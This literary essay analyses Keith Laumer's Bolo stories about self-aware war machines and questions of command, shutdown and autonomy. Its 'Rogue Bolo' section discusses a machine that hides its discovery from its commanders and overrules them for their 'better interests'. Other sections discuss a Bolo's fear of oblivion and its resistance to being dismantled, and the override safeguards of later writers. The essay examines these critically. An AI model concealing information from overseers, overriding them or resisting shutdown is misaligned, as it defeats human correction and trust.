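# Obedience, autonomy and human control in Keith Laumer's Bolo stories

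## Laumer's war machines and why officials feared them

The Bolos are giant tanks in a series of science fiction stories that the American writer Keith Laumer published between 1960 and 1986. Early models need a human operator. Later ones are self-aware and direct themselves, and they go on defending humanity after their commanders have died, forgotten them or come to fear them. Much of the series is about who may give such a machine an order, how it tells a lawful order from a false one, and what it does when no order comes. In the review *Who Guards the Guards?*, Brown (2016), a retired reserve officer, reads the stories as an early exploration of autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets.

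Laumer (1925–1993) knew soldiers and officials firsthand. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laumer, Keith*, he served in the US Army from 1943 to 1945, took a degree in architecture, spent three years in the Air Force, joined the Foreign Service, and returned to the Air Force as a captain in 1960. His first story appeared in 1959. Besides the Bolo stories, he is best known for a comic series about Retief, a diplomat who solves problems despite his bumbling superiors. Laumer had a stroke in 1971, and *Bolos*, an online essay on the series, reports that some critics find the later stories less sharp.

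| Story | First published | Bolo | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Combat Unit" | *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, November 1960 | Mark XXXIII | A damaged machine wakes among the aliens who are studying it |
| "Courier" (at first "The Frozen Planet") | *If*, September 1961 | *Resartus*, Model M | Criminals threaten Retief with an antique Bolo |
| "The Night of the Trolls" | *Worlds of Tomorrow*, October 1963 | Mark II and Mark III | A warlord in a ruined America tries to destroy one Bolo with another |
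| "The Last Command" | *Analog*, January 1967 | Mark XXVIII | A buried Bolo wakes and advances on a city |
| "A Relic of War" | *Analog*, October 1969 | Mark XXV | A government man comes to disable a town's mascot |
| "Field Test" | *Analog*, March 1976 | Mark XX | An untried self-aware Bolo goes into its first battle |
| "A Short History of the Bolo Fighting Machines" | *Bolo*, 1976 | The whole line | A mock technical history introduces the first collection |
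| "Rogue Bolo" | *Rogue Bolo*, 1986 | Mark XXX | An empire's new Bolo stops trusting the people in charge of it |
| "Final Mission" | *Rogue Bolo*, 1986 | Unit JNA | Two boys wake a museum piece as aliens invade |

A Bolo's Mark number identifies its model. A self-aware Bolo also has its own designation, usually three letters that lead to a nickname, such as Denny for Unit DNE. These machines belong to the Dinochrome Brigade, a military unit, and their designers built them to value its traditions and honour.

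### From crewed tank to self-directing machine

Laumer wrote the stories separately and later gave them a common history. According to a reader's description on the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing, this five-page "Short History" begins with the wooden war wagons of fifteenth-century Bohemia, introduces the Bolo in 1989 as a General Motors product, and traces the line through a Model R of 2807 to the later Mark XX.

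Bolos develop in three stages. In the first, a Bolo is a tank with a crew and a growing set of automatic aids. The second begins with the Mark XV Model M, which the "Short History" calls the first completely automated Bolo. Its designers meant it to run normally with nobody aboard, and it stayed in service on remote worlds for more than two centuries. The third begins with the Mark XX, which directs itself instead of carrying out a programme that somebody has given it, so it can also decide how to interpret an instruction.

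Laumer's dates, sizes and models for the Bolos contradict one another, as the novelist David Weber shows in his *Introduction* to an anthology of Bolo stories. In "Field Test", the first self-aware Bolo is a Mark XX on a colony world, but in "Rogue Bolo" the first self-directing one is a Mark XXX from our own solar system. The *Resartus* of "Courier" weighs fifty tons, though a character in "The Night of the Trolls" says a far earlier Mark II weighs five hundred. The *Resartus* also has the same model letter as the first fully automated Bolo, but it carries a driver. Weber notes that "Combat Unit" never uses the word "Bolo", and suspects that Laumer coined it for "Courier", liked it, and applied it to his earlier machine in later stories. Other writers have continued the series since Laumer's death, and the tidier chronology in their books is largely the work of his publisher, Baen.

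These contradictions do not undermine the three stages, which group the machines by kind rather than by when they were built. The story that contains the oldest Bolos shows most clearly what the earlier kind lacks.

### "The Night of the Trolls"

*The Night of the Trolls* (Laumer, 1963) features two Bolos that lack judgement and remain after the people who programmed them are gone. The narrator, Jackson, a crew member of the starship *Prometheus*, wakes alone in a suspended-animation tank beneath an aerospace base and learns that nearly eighty years have passed. An attack has destroyed the old order, and warlords rule what remains. The *Prometheus* is still in its underground berth. The base's technicians left an unmanned Mark II on automatic sentry duty when they fled, and it still patrols above the ship.

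The Mark II detects intruders by infrared. Jackson turns up his suit's insulation to hide his body heat, then lights a scrap of paper and lets the wind carry it. The Bolo shoots the paper. When armed men drive up to the perimeter fence shortly afterwards, the Bolo aims its heavy guns at them and fires, but the magazines are empty. It fires the empty guns again, retracts them and rolls away. Jackson describes the machine as puzzled and then satisfied, as people talk about a stubborn car, but a heat sensor and a fixed programme account for everything it does. The display still deters the men outside the fence, who do not know that the heavy guns are useless.

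Local people call this machine the Lesser Troll. The Great Troll, a Mark III, stands at the palace gate of the Baron of Filly, and they wrongly believe that the Baron commanded it to guard him. The Baron is Toby Mallon, a shipmate of Jackson's who came out of suspended animation twenty years earlier and revived two others, Banner and Mackenzie. They wanted to reseal the *Prometheus* and launch it, but Mallon wanted to strip the ship and use its contents to make himself a king. In the fight that followed, Banner and Mackenzie reached the Bolos first.

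Before Mallon killed him, Banner programmed the Mark III to fire on anyone who came within fifty yards, except the crew of the *Prometheus*, and to treat Mallon as a stranger. So for two decades Mallon has possessed a Bolo that he cannot approach. Its presence has kept rival barons away, but he fears the bluff will not work much longer.

The Bolos recognise people by an electropass, a clear plastic oval about the size of a silver dollar. Each pass resonates to one person's brain-wave pattern and gives off a signal that a circuit in the Bolo picks up. Mallon has a box of duplicates for the whole crew, but he can't use them because each works only with its owner. He needs a living crewman and has been waiting for one to walk out of the base.

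When Jackson declines a partnership, Mallon chains Jackson's ankle to a cable from a generator and holds a young woman, Renada, hostage. Jackson has one minute inside the Bolo to cancel Banner's instruction and climb out. If he takes longer, or if the guns move, Mallon will electrocute him. Jackson walks out past the bones of men who tried before him, and the Mark III lets him in. He presses the Cancel key, and from then on Mallon can drive the machine.

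Banner's instruction works well as a lock, outlasting him by twenty years and turning away everyone it should. It fails because the Mark III can identify Jackson but cannot consider why he has come. The chain, the hostage and the armed men behind a breastwork fifty yards away are all in plain view, but none of them affects whether the Cancel key works. Within the hour, the Bolo that Banner had turned against Mallon is fighting for Mallon.

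Mallon drives off to destroy the Mark II and get into the ship, where four more crewmen are asleep. He means to put them to work for him. Jackson breaks his arm getting free and reaches the base just ahead of Mallon. He walks towards the Mark II holding his pass, without knowing whether its programme exempts him. It does, and the guns lift to point over his head. In the cockpit he finds Mackenzie's mummified body still gripping the control bar.

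Jackson now has the older machine, which has no ammunition for its heavy guns. He switches off the sentry programme to add what he calls "a little human strategy". He had pulled the fuse of the infrared sensors in Mallon's Mark III while he was inside it. Now he shoots out its searchlight with a light cannon, leaving Mallon with only radar, which is poor at close range. Jackson backs away slowly and lets Mallon gain on him. Mallon, who has not driven a Bolo for years and relies on its automatic systems, drives straight into an open missile silo a hundred yards deep.

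The better machine loses because it has the worse driver. Laumer gives neither Bolo any preference between the two men. One serves Jackson because its programme lists him, and the other serves Mallon because he got into the seat. In both cases, only the humans are morally responsible.

"Courier" has the same kind of theft on a smaller scale. In the Project Gutenberg text, criminals on a merchant ship unload a two-hundred-year-old *Resartus* to force a settlement to hand over Retief and the ship's cook. The pair cripple it by lowering its tread jacks until one track lifts off the ground.

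### The fear of capture and the fear of the machine

In the "Short History", self-directing Bolos exist because of the risk of theft. The e-book publisher SF Gateway prints the relevant passage under the title "An Abbreviated History of the Bolo". In it, military leaders constantly feared that an enemy might capture a Bolo and use it. Laumer's historian thinks capture was perhaps unlikely, but the fear led in time to the Mark XX Model B, which was "self-directing (and, quite incidentally, self-aware)". On this account, the army wanted a weapon that would be useless to a thief, and self-awareness was an unintended result.

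The events of "The Night of the Trolls" supply the reasoning that the passage skips over. Automating a tank removes the driver but doesn't solve the problem of who controls it, since whoever can change the programme can aim the guns. If an army restricts access to the programme, as Banner did, an enemy has to capture an authorised person as well as the machine. To resist that kind of enemy, a Bolo would have to recognise that an authorised man was acting under threat and judge his order invalid. It would have to consider the circumstances and purpose of the order as well as the man's credentials.

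High Command did not welcome the result. Its members, in the historian's words, "now professed to believe" that a Bolo with no operator might run amok. The word "professed" suggests that the historian doubts their sincerity. Weber observes that Laumer had little respect for the highest ranks, and that his plots favour the subordinate who does what is necessary despite high command's opposition. A reader could fairly conclude that the officers disliked the weapon because it reduced the need for officers.

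Still, the officials have reason to be afraid. The Bolo in "The Last Command" is loyal, but it mistakes a city on its own side for an enemy fortress. Officials in the stories call a Bolo outside human control a rogue, whether it has malfunctioned or has thought the matter over and disagreed with them. The two may be hard to tell apart from a command post. Brown reads Laumer as warning against giving machines power over life and death while also showing that humans use that power badly.

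Guarding against one of these two dangers increases the other. An enemy can steal a Bolo that obeys anyone at the controls, but a Bolo that can reject a thief's orders can also refuse a general's. An army could try to build a machine that judges only who is giving an order, not the order itself. Banner's lock works this way, and Mallon gets round it with a generator and a length of chain. Judgement does not fully protect a Bolo from capture either, since an enemy who cannot drive it may still be able to deceive it.

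### Military virtues in place of Asimov's laws

Brown points out that Laumer's Bolos have nothing comparable to the Three Laws that Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Brown argues that laws centred on not harming humans would be "wildly inappropriate" for a weapon of war.

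A Bolo under the First Law could not fire on enemy soldiers, and the clause about inaction would oblige it to protect them from its own side. It could still fight aliens, who are the enemy in many of Laumer's stories, but the Mark XX of "Field Test" faces a human army. The Second Law would make the capture problem worse. It requires obedience to human beings regardless of their side, so the Bolo would have to obey Mallon as much as Banner.

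On Brown's reading, Laumer's designers instead program their machines to respect the classic military virtues of honour, camaraderie, bravery and dedication. This partly solves the problem of theft. Camaraderie is loyalty to particular comrades, so it gives a Bolo a reason to turn away a stranger with the right key, which a rule about humanity at large would not. But the virtues don't resolve High Command's worry. They include no list of forbidden acts, so a Bolo in the middle of a battle must work out for itself what honour requires, which is the freedom the generals disliked.

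Their safety then rests on the machine's character. Brown remarks that loyalty and honour check armed power in the best possible world, and that machines bring a whole new set of problems. Weber finds Laumer's Bolos better than their makers at honour, devotion and duty. He notes that humans repeatedly betray the Bolos, who know it and keep defending them. Weber's judgement draws on the whole run of the stories, evidence that the officers who first inspected a Mark XX did not have.

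## How a Bolo recognises orders, and how it is shut down and woken

A captured Bolo narrates Laumer's "Combat Unit", so the reader can follow each step as it decides whom to obey. At the start, an enemy technician has ordered it into an armoured chamber. It goes in despite disliking the room, which "has the appearance of a trap, but the order has been given". The Bolo calls itself a Mark XXXI in Baen's text, although *Bolos* lists it as a Mark XXXIII.

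### A false order

The enemy took the guns from the machines of the Dinochrome Brigade, cut out much of their minds, used them as wrecking equipment, and then left them to rust. The Bolo remembers only one scene from those years, in which it stands in heavy rain beside a corroded comrade whose Command antennae are gone, with a lump of metal welded in their place. It feels no alarm and thinks this is normal.

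Inside the chamber the Bolo begins to recover. It asks its Command Unit for permission to file a situation report, hears nothing, and files the report anyway. An emergency power pile comes on automatically, and with that small supply the Bolo works through its circuits, fusing a jammed switch and closing a breaker that repair crews use to disconnect its fighting reflexes. It then comes to a dark area it cannot at first identify, and realises that the fault there is blocking its communication with Command. It cuts the connection to "the tampered banks", giving up any immediate hope of reaching Command.

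The Bolo reconsiders the order that sent it into the room only afterwards. It replays its most recent memories and finds that the order came "muffled from my command center", out of the sector it has just cut off. Because of that origin, it concludes that the order was "not a legal command". The Bolo had suspected a trap from the first moment, but it obeyed because the order came through the part of itself that normally carries lawful orders.

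The Bolo cut the circuit to repair damage, not to disobey anyone, and the repair happened to free it. The repair also stopped its own side from using that route, but little was lost because the fault had already blocked it.

A second order comes over a loudspeaker, telling the Bolo to remain stationary. The voice isn't its Commander's, so the Bolo ignores the order and sends heat along the cable until the person at the other end yells. Through the same cable, it then overhears a general berating the technician, who started the crisis by waking the machine when that decision belonged to a "planning cell". The technician protests that the Bolo obeyed the first command and, with its memory cut out, should have been "a docile slave".

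The enemy drops an electrified net over the Bolo, which recharges itself from the current while thrashing its treads as if in pain. It follows the power line back to the enemy's reactor, disengages the damping devices and blows up the research centre, less than two minutes after entering the room.

### The Bolo takes command

Fourteen of the Brigade's twenty machines stand on a ramp nearby. The survivors have withdrawn into their "survival centers", the protected cores where a crippled Bolo keeps its last awareness. Their replies are so faint that the narrator assumes they are at least two thousand kilometres away, but they are about 225 metres away. The narrator gives each of them power, and all but one wake.

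The Brigade has no contact with its Commander and is lost without leadership, so the narrator then takes what it calls the "unprecedented step" of acting in the Commander's place. It is sure the Commander will understand.

It has reasoned this way before. Its recovered memories include the action that earned it a decoration. It had asked permission to leave its assigned mission and attack an enemy battery, and the Commander agreed. Under fire, it then used its main guns without asking again, confident that the Commander would understand there was no time. A human had approved the purpose of that attack and was on hand to judge the result, whereas on the ramp the Bolo is relying on the presumed approval of a man it has not heard from in what must be years.

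The Bolo leads the others against a domed settlement 23 kilometres away, which it describes as an "Enemy population concentration". They surround the dome, break it open, meet no resistance and occupy the power station. Laumer doesn't mention what becomes of the inhabitants. The escape from the chamber is easy to justify, since the enemy was coming at the Bolo with cutting tools, but the attack on the dome is a new offensive. The Bolo attacks because it needs the power station to restore its comrades' energy and call for help. Beforehand, it considers whether the enemy's weakness might be a ruse, and puts the chance at four in a hundred thousand. It never considers whether the war might be over, although it has already inferred from its corroded hull that a great deal of time has passed.

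### A voice with a recorded code

Nearly three hours after the distress call, somebody answers, "Hello, Fifth Brigade, where are you?" The Bolo notices that the speaker's language has changed, that the message ignores normal procedure, and that it asks for a position the distress signal alone should have supplied. The Bolo asks for an identification code instead of answering. After another long wait, the code of its Command Unit arrives. "It is a recording, but I am programmed to accept this," the Bolo notes.

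A stranger then introduces himself as its new Command Unit and acting Commander. Three hundred years have passed. The enemy caught the Brigade in a maintenance depot, and every other Brigade has since died fighting. The two sides have been in stalemate for over two centuries, and almost all their technology has fallen back to a pre-atomic level. This explains the clumsy message, but the Bolo accepts the stranger before it hears his explanation.

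The code therefore establishes authority, which the enemy's unfamiliar voice could not do. It lets authority pass to people who weren't born when the Brigade fell, and a force that expects its officers to die needs some way to do this. But anyone with a copy of the recording can play it, including an enemy who has overrun an old headquarters, whereas even the electropasses in "The Night of the Trolls" worked only for their owners. In "Combat Unit" the man with the recording really is on the Bolo's side, but the Bolo could not have known that from the code alone.

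He orders the Brigade to hold its position "against all assault or negotiation whatsoever" until relief arrives, even if it is destroyed. The relief force will take 47 years to arrive, and the machines must wait hours for headquarters to answer a question.

The order also omits the usual instruction for waiting machines to drop to minimum awareness. The Bolo recognises the omission but sees "no need to rectify" it, because standby saves power and the Brigade now has plenty. It dismisses the others to do as they like and spends the 47 years on music, its literary archives, four nearby stars and the oddity of death. Nobody has forbidden any of this, and it is harmless. Still, the Bolo has acted on its own judgement of what the rule was for, and the people who sent the order do not know that the machines are awake and at leisure.

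Brown describes the aliens as having woken a threat that will destroy the balance of power between them and humanity. Humanity's new Commander is pleased and tells the Bolo that its reactivation could turn the tide, but he is endorsing an offensive that has already taken place. If the two sides had made peace instead of reaching a stalemate, the Bolo would have attacked the same dome for the same reasons, and the first human it spoke to would have had to tell it that it had broken a treaty.

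### "The Last Command"

Seven years after "Combat Unit", Laumer wrote about a Bolo that wakes when its war really is over. *Three 1960s Bolo stories by Keith Laumer* (2019), by the blogger mporcius, gives the fullest account of the plot. On the planet New Devon, an engineer named Pete Reynolds is blasting rock to clear ground for a spaceport. The site holds military ordnance buried after a war that ended seventy years earlier, but the local government hasn't checked its records and doesn't warn Reynolds. The explosions wake a Bolo under two hundred metres of rock. It digs its way out, wrecking a highway overpass, and mistakes the city a few kilometres away for an enemy fortress.

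*Bolos* calls this machine Denny, but Weber gives that name to the Bolo of "Field Test", which is a different model.

The Bolo has no ammunition and crawls at about two miles an hour, which gives Reynolds time to organise an evacuation while the mayor and a journalist get in his way. It stands forty-five feet high and its armour is intact. New Devon's conventional weapons cannot penetrate that armour, and after seventy years of peace the planet has nothing built to fight a Bolo.

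The remaining hope is that the Bolo will obey somebody. Its old commander, Lieutenant James Sanders, is alive at ninety, and the machine may recognise him if he gets close enough. Enemy weapons left the hull so radioactive that going near it will kill him. *Bolos* describes him as an unhappy veteran who knows this and doesn't mind, because he will ride a Bolo once more before he dies. He stops the machine, which weapons had failed to do.

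Sanders can stop the Bolo when the engineers cannot because it already recognises him as its commander. His authority is harder to steal than a recording, but it ends when he dies. If Sanders had died at eighty-nine, the city would have lost its best chance of stopping the Bolo.

Many readers take the story as a tribute to veterans. The online review *The Last Command by Keith Laumer* reports that the editors of the anthology *The World Turned Upside Down* read it this way, stress the soldiers' sense of duty and find even the machines somewhat sympathetic. *Bolos* adds that the authorities abandoned the tanks because repairs cost too much, and sees a parallel with a public that has lost interest in its old soldiers. Weber finds a similar complaint throughout the series and reads it as partly a comment on how American society treated people in uniform in the 1960s and 1970s. He also considers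 Sanders as worthy as any Bolo.

The reviewer instead saw the story as a warning about the danger of leaving intelligent weapons lying around after a war, and thought drones had made that warning more pressing. The reviewer accepts that both readings can stand. Brown, who found the story more moving after retiring from the military himself, also finds both in it.

The same facts in the plot support both readings. The Bolo has been faithful to its last order for seventy years, which is why a veteran might admire it and also why it is heading for a city. It is still loyal, but its picture of the world is out of date, because the people who shut it down left it able to wake with no way to learn that the war had ended. The heroic ending does little to weaken the warning, since the Bolo is stopped only because one man has lived to ninety, and he dies stopping it.

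### The mascot of "A Relic of War"

New Devon shows why a government would want to disable its old machines before they wake. In "A Relic of War", the Concordiat, the interstellar government, sends an agent named Crewe to disable Unit 954, which has sat for a century in the square of a small jungle settlement. The townspeople call it Bobby and enjoy its stories of the war. Brown compares it to the old tanks and guns that stand in front of American town halls, except that this one retains a feeble part of its intelligence and can talk.

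The townspeople refuse to let Crewe touch the Bolo. They see no danger in such a friendly machine, and according to *Bolos* they claim it as salvage, which would put it outside the government's authority.

The outcome gives both sides some support. As mporcius tells it, Crewe switches on the transmitter meant to shut Bobby down, and the signal is picked up by an alien war machine that has lain dormant in the jungle since its side lost the battle there a hundred years before. It attacks, and Bobby defeats it. The town would have had no defender if Crewe had disabled Bobby a day earlier, though the alien machine might have stayed dormant if he had never used the transmitter. The attack also supports Crewe's general concern, because it shows that a machine can lie dormant for a century and then fight again, and the townspeople have now seen that their mascot can still fight.

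They hold a celebration and give Bobby a medal. Crewe makes sure no other enemy machines are active nearby, then shuts Bobby down.

Crewe carries out the act, but the evidence does not settle who makes the final decision. Weber, introducing the story to new readers, mentions a "revelation of who finally decides" and a betrayal but does not name the person. It may be Crewe, in which case the government overrules a town that has just decorated its defender. Or the townspeople may give Bobby up after seeing it in battle. Brown's remark that the events change everyone's viewpoint by the end is compatible with this second reading, and "betrayal" suits friends better than a stranger who arrived with a transmitter and an openly stated purpose.

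Crewe comes to Bobby after the battle, and *Bolos* says that the machine accepts death bravely, as a soldier should. Weber thinks that this is typical of the series. The humans who must destroy obsolete or unreliable Bolos hate the duty and regard it as murder, but the Bolos never forget that they are machines and do not see it that way.

A Bolo can hold that view and still care whether it is destroyed. The narrator of "Combat Unit" finds the statement "I fear oblivion" at the centre of its own personality. The next sentences explain that it wishes to go on performing its function and so must not allow anyone to destroy it. A Bolo that values its existence for the sake of its duty has reason to fight an enemy who tries to dismantle it, but much less reason to fight its own government when that government declares the duty finished. This would explain how one kind of machine can have both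 attitudes, though it is an inference from two stories that Laumer wrote nine years apart.

### The museum piece of "Final Mission"

*Bolos* describes "Final Mission" as the story in which a Bolo survives. A small boy called Dub and his older friend Mick sneak into a shed that serves as their backwater planet's war museum and accidentally activate Unit JNA, or Johnny. An interstellar radio called a SWIFT, also running by accident, powers up the Bolo. This is lucky for the planet, because the Deng, spider-like aliens, are invading in breach of the treaty that ended the last war.

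Dub becomes Johnny's commander although he holds no rank. The adults in office are a poor alternative, since Brown describes the civil officials as venal and the militia as inept. In this story, the boy's attachment to the machine matters more than any credential. This turns out well because Dub is a good child and the invaders are real, but Mick also woke the Bolo, and the next person to break into the shed might have been a thief.

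A local derelict turns out to be General Henry, a hero of the earlier war. Henry fell from power because he refused to burn out the reactors of the Bolo regiments after the fighting ended. Burning out a reactor disables a Bolo permanently, whereas a Bolo in storage can be woken. The invasion proves Henry right, since nobody could have woken Johnny if his reactor had been burned out. But the officials who wanted the reactors burned out also had a case, because doing so would have prevented the emergency on New Devon and Sanders's death. Henry's policy preserves a defence against the next invasion but leaves weapons that can be started by accident.

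Johnny receives honours and time with Dub, and goes back to translating *Gilgamesh*. Nobody in the story shuts it down again.

### The four machines compared

| Story | Who commands | On what basis | What wakes the Bolo | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Combat Unit" | The Bolo itself, then an unknown officer | Lack of contact, then a recorded code | An enemy experiment | It fights the enemy's attempt, and its own side omits the standby order |
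| "The Last Command" | Sanders | The machine knows him | Blasting for a spaceport | Weapons fail, and Sanders stops it |
| "A Relic of War" | Crewe | His government post | It is already awake, and an alien attack returns it to combat | It accepts permanent deactivation |
| "Final Mission" | Dub | His bond with the machine | Two boys and a radio | Nobody tries |

Laumer's Bolos keep their skills and loyalties through centuries of inactivity, but a machine that is buried or stripped of its mind doesn't learn what has changed. The narrator of "Combat Unit" and the Bolo under New Devon both wake and resume the war they remember. Bobby, the Bolo that the government sends a man to disable, has been awake and talking to its neighbours for a hundred years. It knows the people around it best of the four, and it fights the right enemy.

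The publisher's blurb for Laumer's *The Compleat Bolo* (1990) raises the question of whether people can trust their armed servants not to turn on them. No Bolo in these four stories knowingly does so. Bolos endanger people on their own side by misidentifying them. The same kind of mistake would also keep those people from shutting a Bolo down, because a Bolo that accepts shutdown from its own side will resist it from an enemy, as the technician in "Combat Unit" found.

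## When Bolos act without orders or against them

The machines in "Field Test" and "Rogue Bolo" know who the enemy is but still surprise the people in charge of them. Officials tend to call any such machine a rogue, but the word covers several kinds of conduct. A soldier who attacks after an officer tells him to withdraw has disobeyed, while one who attacks when nobody has told him anything has acted without orders. If he attacks when his general merely expected him to run, he has broken no rule, and the general has misjudged him.

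A self-aware Bolo can fight in an autonomous combat mode, in which it chooses its own actions without waiting for human instructions. This makes it easy to confuse acting without orders with acting against them. A Bolo in this mode is supposed to do things that nobody has specifically ordered, and it disobeys only if it goes against an order it was given.

### "Field Test"

Laumer tells "Field Test" through memos, letters, conversations and passages from the Bolo's point of view. The western Concordiat is at war with the eastern People's Republic, in what Brown calls a Cold War setting. When the Republic attacks, the people of Cold City have to evacuate. The defenders have an untested Mark XX, Unit DNE, or "Denny", the first self-aware Bolo.

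Readers give different reasons for the decision to use the Mark XX. In the summary in readerfool's *Bolo* (2024), a general sees the war as an opportunity to test the new weapon. Brown describes leaders with mixed feelings who send Denny out in desperation. Some officers could have had one motive and some the other. But Bick, in *Reading Around in Old SF Magazines*, could not see why the Mark XX posed such a dilemma when the army presumably still had earlier models that would have done the job. If it did, the general's wish to test the weapon explains the decision better than desperation does.

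The enemy bombards Denny with nuclear weapons. According to *Bolos*, the military observers are sure that it will retreat to save itself. Instead it advances, breaks the Republic's line and throws the attackers back. Radiation is already killing the machine when the project manager finds out why it did not pull back. In the last line of the story, Denny answers, "For the honor of the regiment."

In both *Bolos* and Brown's account, Denny does something unexpected but does not disobey an order. Neither mentions an order to withdraw. *Bolos* describes what the observers thought Denny would do, and Brown writes that Denny acted in a way its leaders "completely did not foresee".

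If Denny, like the narrator of "Combat Unit", values its existence for the sake of its duty, running from the battle it was built for would defeat the purpose of surviving. The observers' prediction was still reasonable. An automated tank drives on through a bombardment because it has no idea that it could cease to exist, and they assumed that a self-aware machine, which does know this, would try to save itself.

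The leaders sent Denny to stop an attack, so they could hardly call its advance disobedience when it stopped one. The advance might still count as disobedience if Denny had a standing instruction to preserve itself, which would be natural for an expensive prototype, but no such instruction appears in either account.

Another possibility is that Denny's instructions had a gap. The officers expected a retreat, so they had no reason to order one, and perhaps they did not think to say what Denny should do if it was willing to stay. This would explain why Denny was free to choose but not what it chose, because a machine with no instructions could also have stopped where it was or gone home.

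Denny's answer gives the missing reason. If Brown is right that the designers programmed Bolos to respect honour and bravery, they knew that Denny had these values. They had not worked out what would happen when honour conflicted with survival. Brown calls the result "a triumph of military virtues over common sense". Denny is the first of its kind, so the regiment it has in mind presumably consists of human soldiers and the mindless machines that served with them. Denny followed their tradition literally under nuclear fire, which the officers had apparently not expected anyone to do.

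The best explanation therefore combines the last two readings. Denny's orders left the decision open, and Denny acted on a value its makers had given it, in a way they had not foreseen.

### What the test proved

The battle showed that a Mark XX could fight on under nuclear bombardment and would accept its own destruction to win. It was much weaker evidence against High Command's fear that a Bolo without an operator might run amok. The battle didn't test whether Denny would stop when told to, because nobody told it to stop and its sense of honour never conflicted with its leaders' wishes.

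A test of obedience would have had to set an order against Denny's sense of honour. The officers could have ordered Denny back before it broke the enemy line. Denny might have refused, or it might have thought that a soldier's honour includes obeying an unwelcome order. The victory is consistent with either. It was also won by a single machine, which did not survive for a second test.

The officers learned that they could not predict the most important decision their weapon made. This time their error helped them. If they had been about to sign a truce, or if refugees from Cold City had been on the road ahead, the same advance for the same reason could have been a catastrophe. A sensible army would then have studied Denny's values much more closely before building another.

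Laumer makes this easy to overlook by telling part of the story from the machine's point of view. Brown notes that Bolos are frightening monsters in every respect, yet Laumer humanises this one until the reader cares about it. The project manager, unlike the reader, has only one sentence from the dying machine to explain everything it did. That sentence became the best-known phrase in the series, and a book of Bolo stories by other writers was later titled *The Honor of the Regiment*.

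### "Rogue Bolo"

Ten years after "Field Test", Laumer used the same patchwork method at greater length in "Rogue Bolo". *Bolos* describes the later story as an expansion of the earlier one, although the machine and government are different. An Empire that rules the solar system builds a Mark XXX, Unit CSR, called Caesar. Laumer tells the story in scraps of speech from generals, senators, factory workers, terrorists, aliens and Caesar itself. A Goodreads reviewer compares the effect to a file compiled years later to find out what happened.

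Caesar is new and still in field trials when it receives odd signals from space. It works out that aliens are about to invade and, according to another Goodreads reader, struggles to get itself finished and fully operational in time. Brown writes that it soon realises it cannot trust its human masters, and that "the tail begins to wag the dog". Caesar hides its discovery from its commanders and takes charge of defending humanity. By then it is humanity's only defence against the aliens, and has powers that Brown finds implausible and close to omnipotence.

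Caesar goes well beyond Denny, which fought harder than its leaders expected in a battle they had sent it into. Caesar decides for itself that there is a war and then conducts it. It begins by acting without orders, since nobody has told it to look for an invasion, but Brown also speaks of its "insubordination", which means that it defies its superiors as well.

Caesar is also loyal to something different. Brown judges it unwaveringly loyal to the "better interests" of its creators. An army can check whether a machine is following orders by comparing its actions with those orders. It can't check in the same way whether a machine is serving people's better interests, because the machine decides what those interests are. If the officials object, Caesar can take this as one more sign that they don't understand their own good.

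Publishers and readers describe Caesar very differently. The publisher's description on Goodreads warns of danger to the human race when a self-directed machine "begins to strike out on its own". The blurb of Laumer's *The Compleat Bolo* goes further, describing a war plan "that doesn't take humanity into account". Brown found the opposite, and a Goodreads reader rereading the book after many years thought that even the Bolo that went rogue "was just doing his job". The blurbs are meant to create suspense, and they describe Caesar roughly as a frightened official would see it halfway through the story.

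### Why Caesar does not report the threat

The plot has an obvious hole, because Laumer never explains why Caesar does not tell its own empire's generals about the evidence of an invasion it has found. If a warning would have been enough, Caesar had no need to go rogue, and the real problem was its failure to report. The Bolo of "Combat Unit" filed a report even when nobody was there to receive it.

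One reply is that "Rogue Bolo" is a satire. Brown calls it a satirical farce that abandons the serious tone of the other stories, and contrasts the machine's intelligence with the "intelligence (or lack of it)" of the humans. A Goodreads reviewer complains that the political characters are very simplistic. Readers of such a book are meant to see at once that the generals would ignore or mishandle the warning. Laumer had spent years writing about Retief's incompetent superiors, and his regular readers would have recognised the type.

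Caesar's position in the plot suggests another reply, though Laumer does not spell it out. Caesar is unfinished and depends on people to complete it. If it announces that it has heard voices from space and urgently needs its remaining weapons, the officials may conclude that their new brain is defective and stop work, so staying silent would protect the only defence humanity has.

Neither reply fully answers the objection. Warning fools is not necessarily dangerous, even if they act on the warning badly, and Caesar could have reported the signals first and acted on its own if the generals did nothing. The argument from the unfinished machine would also justify silence from a Bolo that had imagined the signals, and that silence would remove the best chance anyone had of correcting it. The Bolo under New Devon in "The Last Command" was as sure of its enemy as Caesar is, but it had mistaken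 a city full of civilians for that enemy.

Unlike the other machine, Caesar is right. Laumer lets the aliens speak in the book, in capital letters, so the reader knows that the invasion is real. The officials don't have this evidence. They have a powerful new machine that is behaving strangely in the middle of its trials and pushing for its own completion. They are foolish, but they would be right to worry, and a competent general with the same information might well try to switch Caesar off.

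The novel shows that letting a Bolo overrule its commanders would turn out well if the machine were correct, benevolent and much cleverer than everyone else. Laumer gives Caesar all three qualities, so the story cannot show that a Bolo should have this freedom. The Goodreads reviewer who criticizes Laumer's dialogue credits the book with noticing that artificial intelligence is inherently unpredictable, which fits the officials' side of the story better than Caesar's.

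### Safeguards in David Weber's stories

Writers who continued the series after Laumer's death had to explain how an army could keep building such machines for centuries. David Weber's "Miles to Go" (1995) gives the most detailed explanation. Weber invented the mechanisms below, which do not appear in Laumer's stories.

In the text that Baen Books publishes online, Weber gives High Command better grounds for its fear than Laumer's sarcastic historian did. The first self-aware Bolos had crude minds and fairly "bloodthirsty" personalities. Their designers therefore split each machine's mind into separate subsystems, which joined up only in Battle Mode, Weber's version of autonomous combat mode. Nothing in the known galaxy could think faster than a Bolo in Battle Mode. The rest of the time, a Bolo was never fully awake. It had "the initiative of a rock", took instructions literally and depended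 on humans for all direction. It also had several layers of override programming, meant to stop it if it started to run amok.

Restricting the Bolos' autonomy to combat made them more likely to go rogue as they grew old. If a circuit failed, or a file that restrained the machine became corrupted, the fault could switch on its autonomy and wake it in a state of combat. The Bolo had no experience of deciding to wait, ask a question or look around, because its designers had thought that kind of freedom too dangerous.

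Older models also had trouble telling unauthorised visitors from hostile ones. This made Bolos on standby particularly dangerous, since a scavenger or curious farmer who wandered into a forgotten depot could set one off. Weber's Brigade spent decades hunting down abandoned Bolos, from the Mark XX to the Mark XXIII, and burning out their command centres, because accountants had decided that refitting them with safer minds would cost too much.

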